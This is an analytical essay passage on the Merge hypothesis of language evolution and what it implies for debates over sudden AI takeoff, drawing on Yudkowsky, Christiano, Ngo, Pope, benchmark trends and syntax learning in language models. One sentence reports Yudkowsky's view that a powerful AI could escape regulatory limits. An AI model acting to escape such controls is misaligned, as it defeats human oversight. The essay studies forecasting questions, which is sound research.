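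These men had learned arithmetic before they lost their grammar, so language may have helped them learn it. Fedorenko and colleagues respond by pointing to deaf children whose hearing parents don't know a sign language. Some of these children spend years with little or no language. This harms them in many ways and delays some kinds of reasoning, but they can still learn mathematics and think in complex ways about causes. This is good evidence that reasoning does not require a shared language, but weaker evidence about Merge, because many such children invent gesture systems that can have a simple grammar.

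The opposite pattern also occurs. People with Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder, often have an intellectual disability but nearly typical language, and some people with brain damage speak normally but reason poorly. An intact grammar is therefore not enough for good reasoning. Berwick and Chomsky can accept this, because their hypothesis requires only that Merge improved planning in an otherwise healthy brain.

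Fedorenko and colleagues then argue that languages show signs of having adapted to communication. One sign is that speakers tend to keep related words close together. In their example, "Alfred said that Zoe gave pizza to monkeys who wanted bananas", the distances between linked words add up to 13 in English order and 15 in an order like that of Japanese. The totals are 20 and 22 in two mixed orders that languages rarely use. Real sentences in 37 languages had lower totals than randomly reordered ones.

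This is convincing evidence about word order, but Berwick and Chomsky already assign word order to externalization, where they would expect communication to matter. Evidence that communication shaped Merge itself would have to concern hierarchy. Fedorenko and colleagues think hierarchy probably arose because a language has to be easy to learn and able to express many meanings. This is plausible, but it explains only why a hierarchical language is useful and leaves open how people became able to use one.

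They also avoid strong claims about the origin of language, since a trait can evolve for one purpose and later serve another. Their results therefore do not refute the claim that Merge first served thought, but do remove much of its support, because the claim would be easier to believe if people today used syntax to plan and reason.

### Whether aphasia removes Merge

Watumull (2024), in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, replies that all these tests measure performance, not competence. Some people know a language perfectly well but cannot read. Reading is only one use of what they know, so nobody concludes that humans evolved a separate faculty for it. Similarly, a person with aphasia might lose the ability to turn thoughts into sentences, or sentences into thoughts, and still have Merge.

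The reply is reasonable for aphasia, and the bracket calculations support it, since the three men could still handle some kind of nested structure. It explains the brain scans less well. Healthy people have full access to their language, yet the network that processes syntax is largely inactive when they reason. If they use Merge to reason, they must be using it somewhere else in the brain.

Watumull and Hauser have proposed that the mind applies a general set of structure-building procedures to language, music, mathematics and other subjects. If they are right, Merge could matter for thought even when the language network is inactive. But supporters of this view have to show that arithmetic and grammar use the same operation, rather than two operations that both produce nested structures. If the operations are different, the gene or neural connection that matters for grammar might have nothing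 to do with planning.

Watumull also argues that people may think in language without noticing it, so those who report no inner voice are not counterexamples. This makes the claim very hard to test. A better test would be to study people who could no longer build any nested structures, whether in sentences, arithmetic or planning, but had normal memory and attention. If they could no longer plan well, that would support Berwick and Chomsky's account of the first benefit.

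### A larger capacity instead of a new operation

Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, deny that any single new operation made humans different. They attribute human abilities to a rise in information capacity, which they define as the amount of information per unit of time that the mind can store and pass between its systems. Human embryos produce neurons for the cortex, the brain's outer layer, over a longer period than other primate embryos do. Cantlon and Piantadosi suggest that this longer period caused the rise in capacity, and that genetic changes could have extended it gradually.

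Their main objection to theories like Berwick and Chomsky's is that humans are better at too many things. An operation that builds sentences does not obviously help anyone remember a picture. They collected comparisons such as these:

| Task | Humans | Other animals |
|---|---|---|
| Learn to pick the odd one out of three objects (trials needed for 90% accuracy) | 203 at ages 3 to 5; 96 at age 6 | Chimpanzees 2,208; monkeys 3,508 |
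| Tell sequences apart (trials needed for 90% accuracy) | 30 | Macaques 400 |
| Reproduce a sequence of locations (longest sequence above chance) | 6 locations | Baboons 3 or 4, consistently |
| Remember new pictures | More than 2,500 in about 5 hours | Baboons 3,500 to 5,000 in 3 to 5 years |

These are large differences in tasks that involve no grammar. But even the youngest children in the first comparison could already talk, and language may have helped them. Cantlon and Piantadosi agree that words make complex ideas easier to handle. They report that chimpanzees trained to use tokens for "same" and "different" can compare one relation with another, which apes without such training often fail to do. Some of the human advantage in learning could therefore result from language rather than cause it. Language is unlikely to explain all of the advantage, because the difference in the number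 of neurons exists before birth.

For syntax, the theory predicts that other animals can learn a little hierarchical structure, and that people and animals with better memories can learn more. In one experiment, researchers taught sequences of symbols to adults from the Amazon, American adults and children, and macaques. The training sequences fitted either a hierarchical rule or a simple order. People in all three groups tended to apply the hierarchical rule to new combinations, and children with better working memory did so more often. Macaques applied it only after extra training. Crows and their relatives later did at least as well as the macaques.

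People also struggle with nested clauses. "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed" is grammatical, but few can follow it. (The mouse saw the chef, who attacked the senator, who laughed.) Cantlon and Piantadosi take this as evidence that hierarchy depends on capacity. Defenders of Merge expect the same failure, because they think memory limits what people can do with an unlimited procedure. The two theories disagree about whether an ape with human memory could learn grammar. Cantlon and Piantadosi's theory implies that it could, while Berwick and Chomsky's implies that it would also need Merge.

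Cantlon and Piantadosi use a computer model to show how a gradual increase in memory could produce an abrupt change in ability. Cantlon says in Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique* that differences in degree "lead to differences in the kind". The model looks for the shortest rule that generates a sequence. Suppose that each letter counts as one unit and that the rule "repeat *ab* n times" counts as four: "repeat", *a*, *b* and n. The rule is as long as *abab* but shorter than *ababab*, so finding it helps a learner who can remember six letters but not one who can remember only four. In the actual model, patterns became detectable once memory exceeded four or five items.

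The model counts against the argument that a large change in behavior needs a new mental operation. But it doesn't explain where recursion came from, because it already includes an operation called "pair", which can act on its own output. To describe *abb*, the model first pairs *b* with *b* and then pairs *a* with the result. This operation is very close to Merge, except that its pairs are ordered. The model shows how a poor memory could hide recursion in a creature that already had it.

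Chimpanzees also pose a problem for the idea that memory alone explains the human advantage. After a year of practice, some could remember the locations of five numerals about as well as people could. Five items is close to the model's threshold, but chimpanzees have no comparable grammar. Cantlon and Piantadosi can point to other tests in which chimpanzees do far worse, such as a card-matching game where they struggle to track even four cards and people can track twelve. But Cantlon and Piantadosi still need to specify which kind of memory syntax requires, and how much.

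### Accumulated knowledge

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes much of the human advantage to culture. He argues that humans succeed less because each person is clever than because people learn from others and add to what they learn. No one working alone invents a bow, a canoe or a safe way to prepare a poisonous plant. European explorers often starved in places where local people lived well, even though they had the same brains as the locals and full command of a language.

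Henrich published a simple model of this process in 2004. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the population, but most copies are worse than the original. If N people take part, the average skill changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N).

Here α measures how much skill a typical copy loses, and β measures how much copies vary. A large population is more likely to include someone whose lucky error improves on the original. If α is seven times β, skill grows only when more than about 620 people learn from each other. For a harder skill, with α eight times β, the group must exceed about 1,700. Henrich used the model to explain why people in Tasmania seem to have lost some tools after rising seas cut them off from Australia. Archaeologists dispute that case, and studies of recent hunter-gatherers do not consistently find more complex tools in larger populations.

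Fedorenko and colleagues also think language changed our species mainly by letting one generation pass its knowledge to the next. Syntax would then be valuable because it makes instructions and stories more precise, and its value would grow as people had more to teach.

Culture may have produced some of the grammar too. In *What enables human language?* (*Science*, 2025), Inbal Arnon and colleagues propose a biocultural framework in which language depends on several capacities with separate evolutionary histories. These include the ability to learn new sounds and to learn structure, and the motivation to share information. Other species have some of these capacities, but only humans combine them all. Languages develop further as each generation learns from the last.

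Simon Kirby, one of Arnon's co-authors, tested the last part of this idea in 2008 with Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith. They taught people made-up words for moving shapes, then taught each person's answers to the next person. When the experimenters removed words that had come to stand for several pictures, the words developed regular parts for color, shape and movement, although no one was trying to invent a system. The experiment shows that people can create grammatical regularities without any genetic change. But the participants already spoke a language with full syntax, so it cannot show that culture would produce recursion in people who lacked Merge.

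Culture also cannot be the whole explanation, because other primates don't reach the level of human children even when people give them extra social contact. Cantlon and Piantadosi infer that humans must be better at learning itself. In one study they cite, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned the first two stages of a puzzle box by watching others, but only children aged three and four learned the third. The capacity and culture accounts fit together, since a better memory lets people learn longer procedures from each other. Neither account rules out Merge as one of the things humans needed.

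### The long wait for farming and writing

If people had Merge by 100,000 years ago, they lived with it for almost 90,000 years, or about 3,000 generations, before anyone farmed. Farming began in Southwest Asia about 11,500 years ago, and writing a little over 5,000 years ago.

Berwick and Chomsky describe the innovations that followed Merge as "perhaps culturally driven" and do not claim that Merge alone produced them. They therefore depend on something like Henrich's process to explain most of what people have achieved. They also admit in *Why Now?*, the first chapter of *Why Only Us*, that it is "virtually impossible" to say whether people had language even 80,000 years ago.

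The delay is harder to reconcile with their claim about Merge's first benefit. If Merge greatly improved planning and inference, one might expect better tools and hunting methods soon afterwards. A modest improvement, such as one that produced the 10% reproductive advantage discussed earlier, would fit the delay better.

Even if capacity rose gradually, there was still a long delay before farming. Berwick and Chomsky cite an estimate that the human brain reached its present size about 100,000 years ago. If that is right, people had roughly their present capacity for almost 90,000 years before they farmed. Cantlon and Piantadosi need culture to explain this delay as much as Berwick and Chomsky do.

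Henrich's account predicts slow and uneven progress, because small groups can lose skills as well as gain them. It doesn't by itself explain why farming began when it did. People in Southwest Asia, China, New Guinea and the Americas began farming independently within several thousand years of the end of the last ice age. Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued in 2001 that before then the climate was too dry and unstable for farming, and that plants grew poorly because there was less carbon dioxide in the air. A change in climate explains the timing better than a new mutation, which could not have reached all these separate populations so quickly.

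The ancestors of some early farming peoples had been apart for tens of thousands of years, so these peoples probably inherited the necessary abilities from people who never farmed. But the delay before farming doesn't show how those abilities arose. It would be just as long whether Merge appeared in one child 100,000 years ago or syntax developed over the previous half a million years. Most societies never invented writing, yet their children can learn to read, so an ability can remain unused even longer.

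## The hypothesis as a precedent for sudden jumps in AI

People who debate how quickly AI will improve often treat human evolution as a precedent. They call the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it the takeoff. Some expect it to last years or decades, others only hours or months. Those who expect a short takeoff often reason from the difference between humans and chimpanzees:

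1. Humans and chimpanzees have similar genes and a fairly recent common ancestor.
2. Humans can do vastly more, such as build nuclear plants and travel to the moon.
3. So a small change to a mind like a chimpanzee's can produce general intelligence, the ability to learn many kinds of tasks that one's ancestors never faced.
4. AI developers could find an equivalent change.
5. So AI may improve suddenly when they find it.

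The third step doesn't follow directly from the first two, because close relatives can still differ in many ways. *Secret sauce for intelligence*, a wiki page about this debate, cites the human genome's size of about 750 megabytes (three billion DNA letters at two bits each) as an upper limit on how much of the mind's design evolution had to specify. Writers on AI takeoff often say that chimpanzees share 95% of our DNA, which would leave a difference of about 37 megabytes. Most of that probably has no effect on the brain, but the rest could still include thousands of separate changes.

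The time since the split is also short only by comparison. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander compares the seven million years since the split with the 500 million since the Cambrian period, when most of the main animal groups appeared. The first span is 1.4% of the second, and 1.4% of the seventy years of AI research is about one year. Alexander calls this conversion forced. On the same scale, the 30,000 years of the narrowest window for Merge would be a day and a half, but this figure should not be used as a forecast.

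### The premise that Merge would supply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential advocate of the view that AI could improve very suddenly, acknowledged the gap in the argument in *Hard Takeoff* (2008). He wrote that the difference between humans and chimpanzees "lightly suggests a critical threshold" in general intelligence, like a machine that becomes far more powerful once someone adds the last gear. He called the suggestion light because the two lineages had split long enough ago to evolve a good deal since.

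If one mutation produced Merge, and Merge produced the human advantage, this reservation would no longer apply. The last gear would be a single operation with a one-line definition. Chomsky describes Merge in a similar way in the interviews in The Marginalian, saying that "as soon as you have that", an infinite variety of structured expressions becomes available. The hypothesis is therefore a very convenient precedent for someone who expects sudden jumps in AI.

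People debating AI takeoff call a single missing ingredient of this kind the secret sauce. *Secret sauce for intelligence* distinguishes it from a "missing gear", a minor adjustment that completes a machine whose other parts are already in place. Merge resembles a missing gear if viewed as a slight rewiring that connects older systems, and a secret sauce if viewed as the operation behind all structured thought. The difference matters for AI because a missing gear is useful only to someone who already has the other parts.

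A small change can also be very hard to find. Animal brains have evolved for hundreds of millions of years, and only one known species has Merge. If a very lucky mutation was responsible, people can wonder about it only because they belong to the species that had it. The hypothesis would then show that such a change exists, but not that AI developers are likely to find its equivalent soon.

### What writers on takeoff say about language

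Direct appeals to Merge seem to be rare in the debate over AI takeoff, even though the hypothesis closely fits the argument for sudden jumps. The best-known versions of that argument rely on a comparison between humans and chimpanzees, and do not specify which evolutionary change made the difference.

Yudkowsky came closest to naming the change in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), where he guessed that better models of oneself supported recursion, which enabled language, which led to politics and to selection for outwitting others. But he described a series of improvements, each making the next more likely, and wrote that "it wasn't one optimization" that put humans ahead. This is nearly the opposite of the single-mutation hypothesis. A reader of *Hard Takeoff*, which he published a week later, commented that the final cog might have been language. The reader meant words, as a way of handling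 abstract ideas, and did not mention syntax.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) listed the course of human evolution among the evidence, along with the progress of computer chips and chess programs. He proposed that each side of the debate state its view as a curve showing how much ability a given investment in intelligence adds. A mutation for Merge would be a very steep point on such a curve.

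Yudkowsky's argument depended even less on a mutation by the time of his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the book's website, describes the human brain as a larger and slightly upgraded version of the chimpanzee's, and stresses that our ancestors' brains changed gradually. It lists communication as only one possible reason for the gap between humans and chimpanzees, along with abstract concepts, some unknown factor, or a mixture of several.

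*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology, treats the evolutionary argument and the search for a simple ingredient separately. It calls the first "hominid variation" and the second "one algorithm", and finds neither convincing. It mentions language as an innovation that may have made groups of humans more intelligent without making individuals much more so. Berwick and Chomsky, by contrast, hold that Merge first improved one person's thinking.

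Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which today's language models lack. He locates it in the cortex, which he regards as one learning procedure repeated across about 100 million similar units. He guesses that AI using such a procedure could reach human level on something like a single gaming graphics card. He treats language as a result of this learning. Children who grow up without a grammatical language create one, as deaf children did in Nicaragua, and he takes this as a sign of how powerful human learning is. Merge would be a different ingredient, because it builds structures but doesn't learn.

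### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expects a more gradual takeoff, answered the chimpanzee argument in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, which Alexander quotes at length. Christiano wrote that natural selection did not mainly favor chimpanzees that could make technology, do science or pass on culture, and that the abilities that make humans so successful overlap only partly with those chimpanzees need. A simple change that made chimpanzees much better at science would therefore not be surprising, because there had been little selection for that ability. AI developers try to make each system more useful than the last, so they should find such changes early and in small steps.

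Alexander compares evolution to a company that designs excellent products but forgets to open a sales department. When it opens one, sales leap from almost nothing to millions, though the products have barely changed. Competing AI companies are unlikely to overlook something so profitable for long. AI Impacts makes a similar point and infers that selecting for human-like success could at some stage produce an agent with a chimpanzee-sized brain that was humanlike but somewhat less capable.

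Christiano can accept the single-mutation hypothesis without giving up his reply, because he already allows for simple changes with large effects. The premise that Merge cannot be partly present would be a problem for him. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* (2020) gives two reasons why a technology may appear suddenly. Few people may have been working on it, as with airplanes before the Wright brothers, or its parts may be of little use until they are all combined, as with nuclear weapons. Christiano explains human intelligence in the first way. An indivisible Merge would fit the second better, because even strong selection for syntax could not favor an intermediate stage if none existed.

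A precedent for sudden jumps is probably the most useful thing the linguistic argument could give people who expect a sudden AI takeoff. The precedent depends more on the claim that Merge appeared in a single step than on the number of mutations. It also assumes that no useful systems exist between bare words and full Merge, and Rizzi's intermediate grades and Progovac's two-word grammar weaken that assumption considerably. AI developers don't have to wait for a lucky mutation to get recursion. A programmer can write a recursive procedure in a few lines, and programmers have done so since the 1950s without producing general intelligence.

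Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the reply in a long online exchange. Yudkowsky agreed that progress should look somewhat different when developers aim for generality, but he noted that people can design nuclear plants with brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting each other. He inferred that a "small design enhancement" to a mind adapted to chimpanzee problems can make it far more general, whatever traits selection favored. He also rejected the intuition that 95% of a technology should bring at least 10% of its impact, pointing out that no nonhuman primate drives a car even with ten times the human accident rate.

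Yudkowsky is right that aiming at usefulness doesn't guarantee a smooth path to it. But he treats the enhancement as small mainly because selection adds few genes in the available time, and several million years is enough time for a fairly long series of changes. A confirmed mutation for Merge would have strengthened his case here. Without one, the comparison shows that some path leads from a chimpanzee-like mind to ours, but it is much weaker evidence of how steep that path is.

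### Ngo's doubts about developers

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, examined Christiano's reply in 2020 and found it plausible but far from fully convincing. He split it into two questions. Would human progress have been much less abrupt if evolution had been selecting for culture all along? And will AI developers avoid the kind of omission that Christiano attributes to evolution?

On the first, Ngo considered three explanations for why other animals have so little culture and gave each a rough probability. Culture may be of little use until an animal has other abilities (40%). It may be useful but hard to select for, since a speaker gains nothing without a listener (45%). Or the skills may be too complex to acquire easily (15%). Only the second explanation fits Christiano's reply well.

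The first explanation would allow abrupt change even under steady selection. Suppose that each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, and that the skill dies out at the first failure. The expected number of attempts up to and including that failure is

1/(1 − p).

If each generation copies a piece of knowledge with probability p, the knowledge lasts 1/(1 − p) generations on average. This is 10 when p is 90%, 20 when p is 95% and 100 when p is 99%, so a modest improvement in copying can make knowledge last much longer. However, some skills are easier to copy than others. As copying improves, simple skills would start to last before difficult ones, so the total amount of culture could still rise smoothly.

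Under the third explanation, Ngo asks whether recursive syntax needed a complex adaptation or reflected thought patterns that people already had. He leaves the question open and comes no closer than this to discussing Merge. Either answer would conflict with Berwick and Chomsky's view that recursive syntax was new but simple.

On the second question, Ngo doubts that developers are as alert as Christiano supposes. AI researchers largely neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized them in a 1969 book. Developers also choose a training procedure rather than design a modern system in detail, and the procedure adjusts billions of numbers whose roles they understand poorly. They may train a system on tasks that are easy to score and hope that broader abilities follow, much as selection for survival happened to produce people who could do physics. An insight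 that arrives late, when computing power is cheap, may also produce a larger jump than it would have earlier.

Christiano's reply can still partly hold, because it doesn't require developers to be clever. They only need to keep judging systems by their usefulness and building on the better ones, whereas evolution never selected for usefulness in science or engineering. Ngo's objection is strongest where usefulness is hard to measure in training. An important ability could then stay weak for years, as he says, and improve quickly once someone learned how to train it.

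### Pope and the knowledge that animals lose

In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), Quintin Pope offers an explanation of the human jump that requires no new mental operation. In his account, nearly everything an animal learns during its life disappears when it dies, and only the slow change in genes carries over, whereas humans pass some of what they learn to their children.

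Pope assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years. One person's brain then makes about 1.26 billion updates for each one that evolution makes. Even if only one part in 10,000 of this learning enters the shared culture, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. Ancestral brains could have improved smoothly, with little visible result, until people could pass on enough knowledge for it to build up.

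Pope then argues that AI developers have no comparable reserve to release. They use most of their computing power to train one large model, rather than running a billion steps of learning, erasing the result and making one small change to the design. A sudden jump in humans therefore gives no reason to expect one in AI. He still thinks a fast takeoff is possible, through AI that does AI research or gathers its own training data, but he wants people to judge those mechanisms on their own evidence.

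A defender of Merge could say that syntax made it possible for humans to pass on so much. Pope's argument would still hold, because even if a tiny change in the brain had made it possible to keep that learning, the size of the jump would come from the vast amount that each generation had been losing. AI developers have no equivalent of that lost learning. Berwick and Chomsky's version, in which Merge came before communication, fits Pope's mechanism less well.

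Pope's weaker point is his assumption that no similar bottleneck remains. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that poor long-term memory and an inability to keep learning may be holding AI back, and that something could "click" once developers fix them. A model that forgets what it worked out in each conversation somewhat resembles an animal whose knowledge dies with it. It loses less than Pope's animals do, because developers keep the trained model and can train the next one on records of its work. His argument therefore counts strongly against a jump as large as the human one, but less strongly against a smaller jump.

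### Four claims in one analogy

The chimpanzee argument combines four claims, each of which can be true without the others. The first is that a minor change in a brain or program makes a large difference (a small cause). The second is that a short procedure accounts for most of intelligence (a simple algorithm). The third is that an ability improves abruptly (a sudden capability), and the fourth is that the world changes abruptly (a sudden effect).

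| Claim | What a single mutation for Merge would add | What remains without it |
|---|---|---|
| Small cause | One change that completed a major ability | The chimpanzee comparison, with an unknown number of changes |
| Simple algorithm | A simple operation for building structures | Arguments from the small genome and the uniform cortex |
| Sudden capability | A child with an ability that neither parent had | Thresholds that gradual change can cross |
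| Sudden effect | Very little | Feedback, such as AI that improves AI |

A small change can have a large effect without adding a new ingredient. Yudkowsky's favorite example is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 from layers of graphite and uranium. Its behavior depended on k, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. After n rounds, the number of fissions per round has changed by a factor of kⁿ. With k = 0.9994, 1,000 fissions dwindle to about 2 after 10,000 rounds. With k = 1.0006, the value Fermi reached, they grow to about 400,000. The only difference between the two cases is slightly more of the same material. Fermi could calculate that the change would come between the 56th and 57th layers. Nobody can make such a calculation for intelligence, so the example shows that thresholds are possible without showing that AI is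 near one.

A simple algorithm can produce gradual progress. Researchers knew the main method for training neural networks by the 1980s, but it became powerful only as computers grew faster and data more plentiful. *Secret sauce for intelligence* says more generally that people could discover the key idea early but lack the hardware to run it well. Merge would also be weak evidence that intelligence rests on a simple algorithm. Its definition is simple, but Martins and Boeckx's objection about levels of description applies, and a procedure for forming sets doesn't explain how people learn, remember or decide what to do.

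A sudden capability doesn't have to have a simple explanation or a small cause. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that, in our ancestors, several abilities might each have had to become good enough before they worked well together. The single-step claim would support this part of the analogy even if Merge depended on dozens of mutations, as long as the last step was abrupt. But it would support a sudden jump in only one ability, since nobody in the Merge debate claims that the first person to have Merge could suddenly do everything that modern people can.

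Even a sudden capability may change the world slowly, as the long gap between the origin of syntax and the start of farming suggests. Steady improvement can also change the world suddenly. Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports some progress on a test, but when it goes from 66 to 200, everything changes.

Debates on takeoff often depend on this last claim. Christiano predicts that world output will double over a four-year period, growing about 19% a year, before it first doubles in a single year. The world economy currently takes about 25 years to double. Yudkowsky replies that regulation could keep useful AI out of the economy until a much more powerful system escaped such limits, so growth might not speed up beforehand. Neither position depends on how syntax evolved.

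If the single-mutation hypothesis is false, the argument for sudden jumps loses a possible support that its main advocates had hardly used. They can still argue that a brain three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, with some rewiring, was enough for science. But by the figures in *If Anyone Builds It*, the largest AI models grew about a thousandfold in four years, from 1.5 billion adjustable numbers in GPT-2 to an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion in GPT-4, which amounts to five successive fourfold increases. Although GPT-4 was far more useful than GPT-2, no single increase opened a gap like the one between humans and chimpanzees. Either size affects AI differently from brains, or the models had not yet reached the threshold.

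### Steady averages and a steep test

Measurements of AI progress since then give some support to both sides. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines results from many tests into a single Capabilities Index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists scores of 142.3 for OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, and 150 for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) lists a score of 167 for that model. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and the 17-point rise from GPT-5 to Astra took about 13 months. Epoch found that progress sped up after April 2024, but the index shows no leap of several years at once.

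ARC-AGI-3 looks very different. It tests whether a system can work out how to act in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best score was 0.5% when the Foundation released the test in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on the standard harness, the common software the Foundation uses to run different models.

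A steep rise like this can come from gradual improvement. Suppose that a task takes 50 steps, that a system must get all of them right, and that it gets each one right with probability p. It then completes the task with probability p⁵⁰:

| Accuracy on each step | Chance of completing all 50 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 97.6% | about 30% |
| 99.1% | about 64% |

The real test has a more complicated structure, but these figures nearly reproduce its three scores. In the last row, the example system has no new ingredient, but it makes about a tenth as many mistakes as in the first.

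The software around a model, its harness, also affects its score. On the day Astra scored 62.7%, it scored 99.9% with another harness, which used features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context, the information available to it as it works. That gain of 37 points came without any change to the model. The intermediate score in July also came from a different company, Anthropic. If one undisclosed technique explained the rise, both companies would have had to find it within months of each other and apply it to different degrees. Better training, more computing power, improved memory and practice on similar tasks could all have contributed.

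People who design tests also tend to choose tasks that current systems fail, since they learn little from a test that every system passes. Scores on a new test therefore often start near zero, where a small improvement can soon produce a large rise. AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by how many years of earlier progress it equals. It excludes cases where a measure first rises from zero, because they have no earlier trend for comparison. By this standard, six months of results on a new test cannot show a discontinuity in AI as a whole.

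The steady index doesn't rule out a sudden jump either. An average over many tests can hide a sharp change in one ability, and steady progress so far doesn't exclude a jump later. To test whether a single ingredient is missing, researchers would need to add and remove it while holding everything else constant. The explanation would be stronger if adding it raised the system's results on many unrelated tests at once.

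### Language models and syntax

Language models are more directly relevant to Merge because they produce complex grammatical sentences even though no one built Merge into them. A model starts with random settings, and its developers train it to predict the next piece of text.

Early experiments gave mixed results on whether such training leads to hierarchical rules. In *Does Syntax Need to Grow on Trees?*, Thomas McCoy, Robert Frank and Tal Linzen (2020) trained neural networks to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted two rules, moving the first auxiliary verb or moving the main clause's auxiliary. The tests used sentences for which the two rules give different questions, as Crain and Nakayama had done with children. Only networks with a built-in tree structure consistently favored the hierarchical rule. This seemed to support the view that a learner needs something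 like Merge from the start.

Shikhar Murty and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, then trained transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, on similar tasks. They kept training them long after they had mastered the training examples. With the extra training, many of the networks eventually switched to the hierarchical rule, although their design included no tree structure and no one added a new operation. A learner can therefore appear to have gained a new operation when it has only kept adjusting the parts it already had.

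These results show that a system can learn to follow hierarchical rules without an innate Merge, but not that children do so. The India Forum (2026) points out that speech reaches children as a continuous stream with no reliable gaps between words, whereas written text already has spaces. Children also hear fewer than 100 million words by about age 12, on common estimates, while developers train large models on trillions. Since children need so much less data, they may well start with more built in.

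A Chomskyan could add that a trained network might contain something equivalent to Merge. The experiments don't settle this, because they measure what the networks do and not how they do it. But if ordinary training can assemble such a procedure through many small adjustments, it doesn't have to come from one sudden change in design. At least for machines, this weakens the inference that an operation had a single cause because it is simple.

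How much the evidence from language models weakens the evolutionary hypothesis depends on whether training is more like evolution or a child's learning. *LLM Language Learning as Evolution* proposes that training is more like natural selection, compressed from thousands of years into months. On that view, a finished model corresponds to a newborn with an evolved capacity, so the huge amount of text it trained on is not an unfair advantage. Pope instead compares training to learning within a lifetime. Both comparisons leave out that the models learn from sentences written by people who already had syntax, while the first humans with Merge had no such sentences to learn from.

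If the ability to produce unlimited structured sentences were the main difference between humans and chimpanzees, AI systems that gained it should have gained most other human abilities at the same time. GPT-3 wrote fluent English in 2020 but reasoned unreliably and could not carry out long projects. Defenders of Merge can reply that GPT-3 imitated the products of structured thought but lacked the thought itself. Even so, its developers had reproduced the outward signs of syntax without the other abilities. *If Anyone Builds It* accepts part of this point, saying that language may not be a threshold for AI because AI systems had some knowledge of it from the start.

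A closer parallel to human evolution would be a group of artificial agents that had never encountered a human language and had to invent one. Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel tried a simple version of this in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (2017). Their simulated agents had to cooperate to reach goals, and they began to combine symbols for actions, places and other agents. The messages were short and had no embedded phrases. If larger groups with harder goals invented recursive sentences, researchers could check whether recursion appeared in one step and whether the agents improved at other tasks at the same time.
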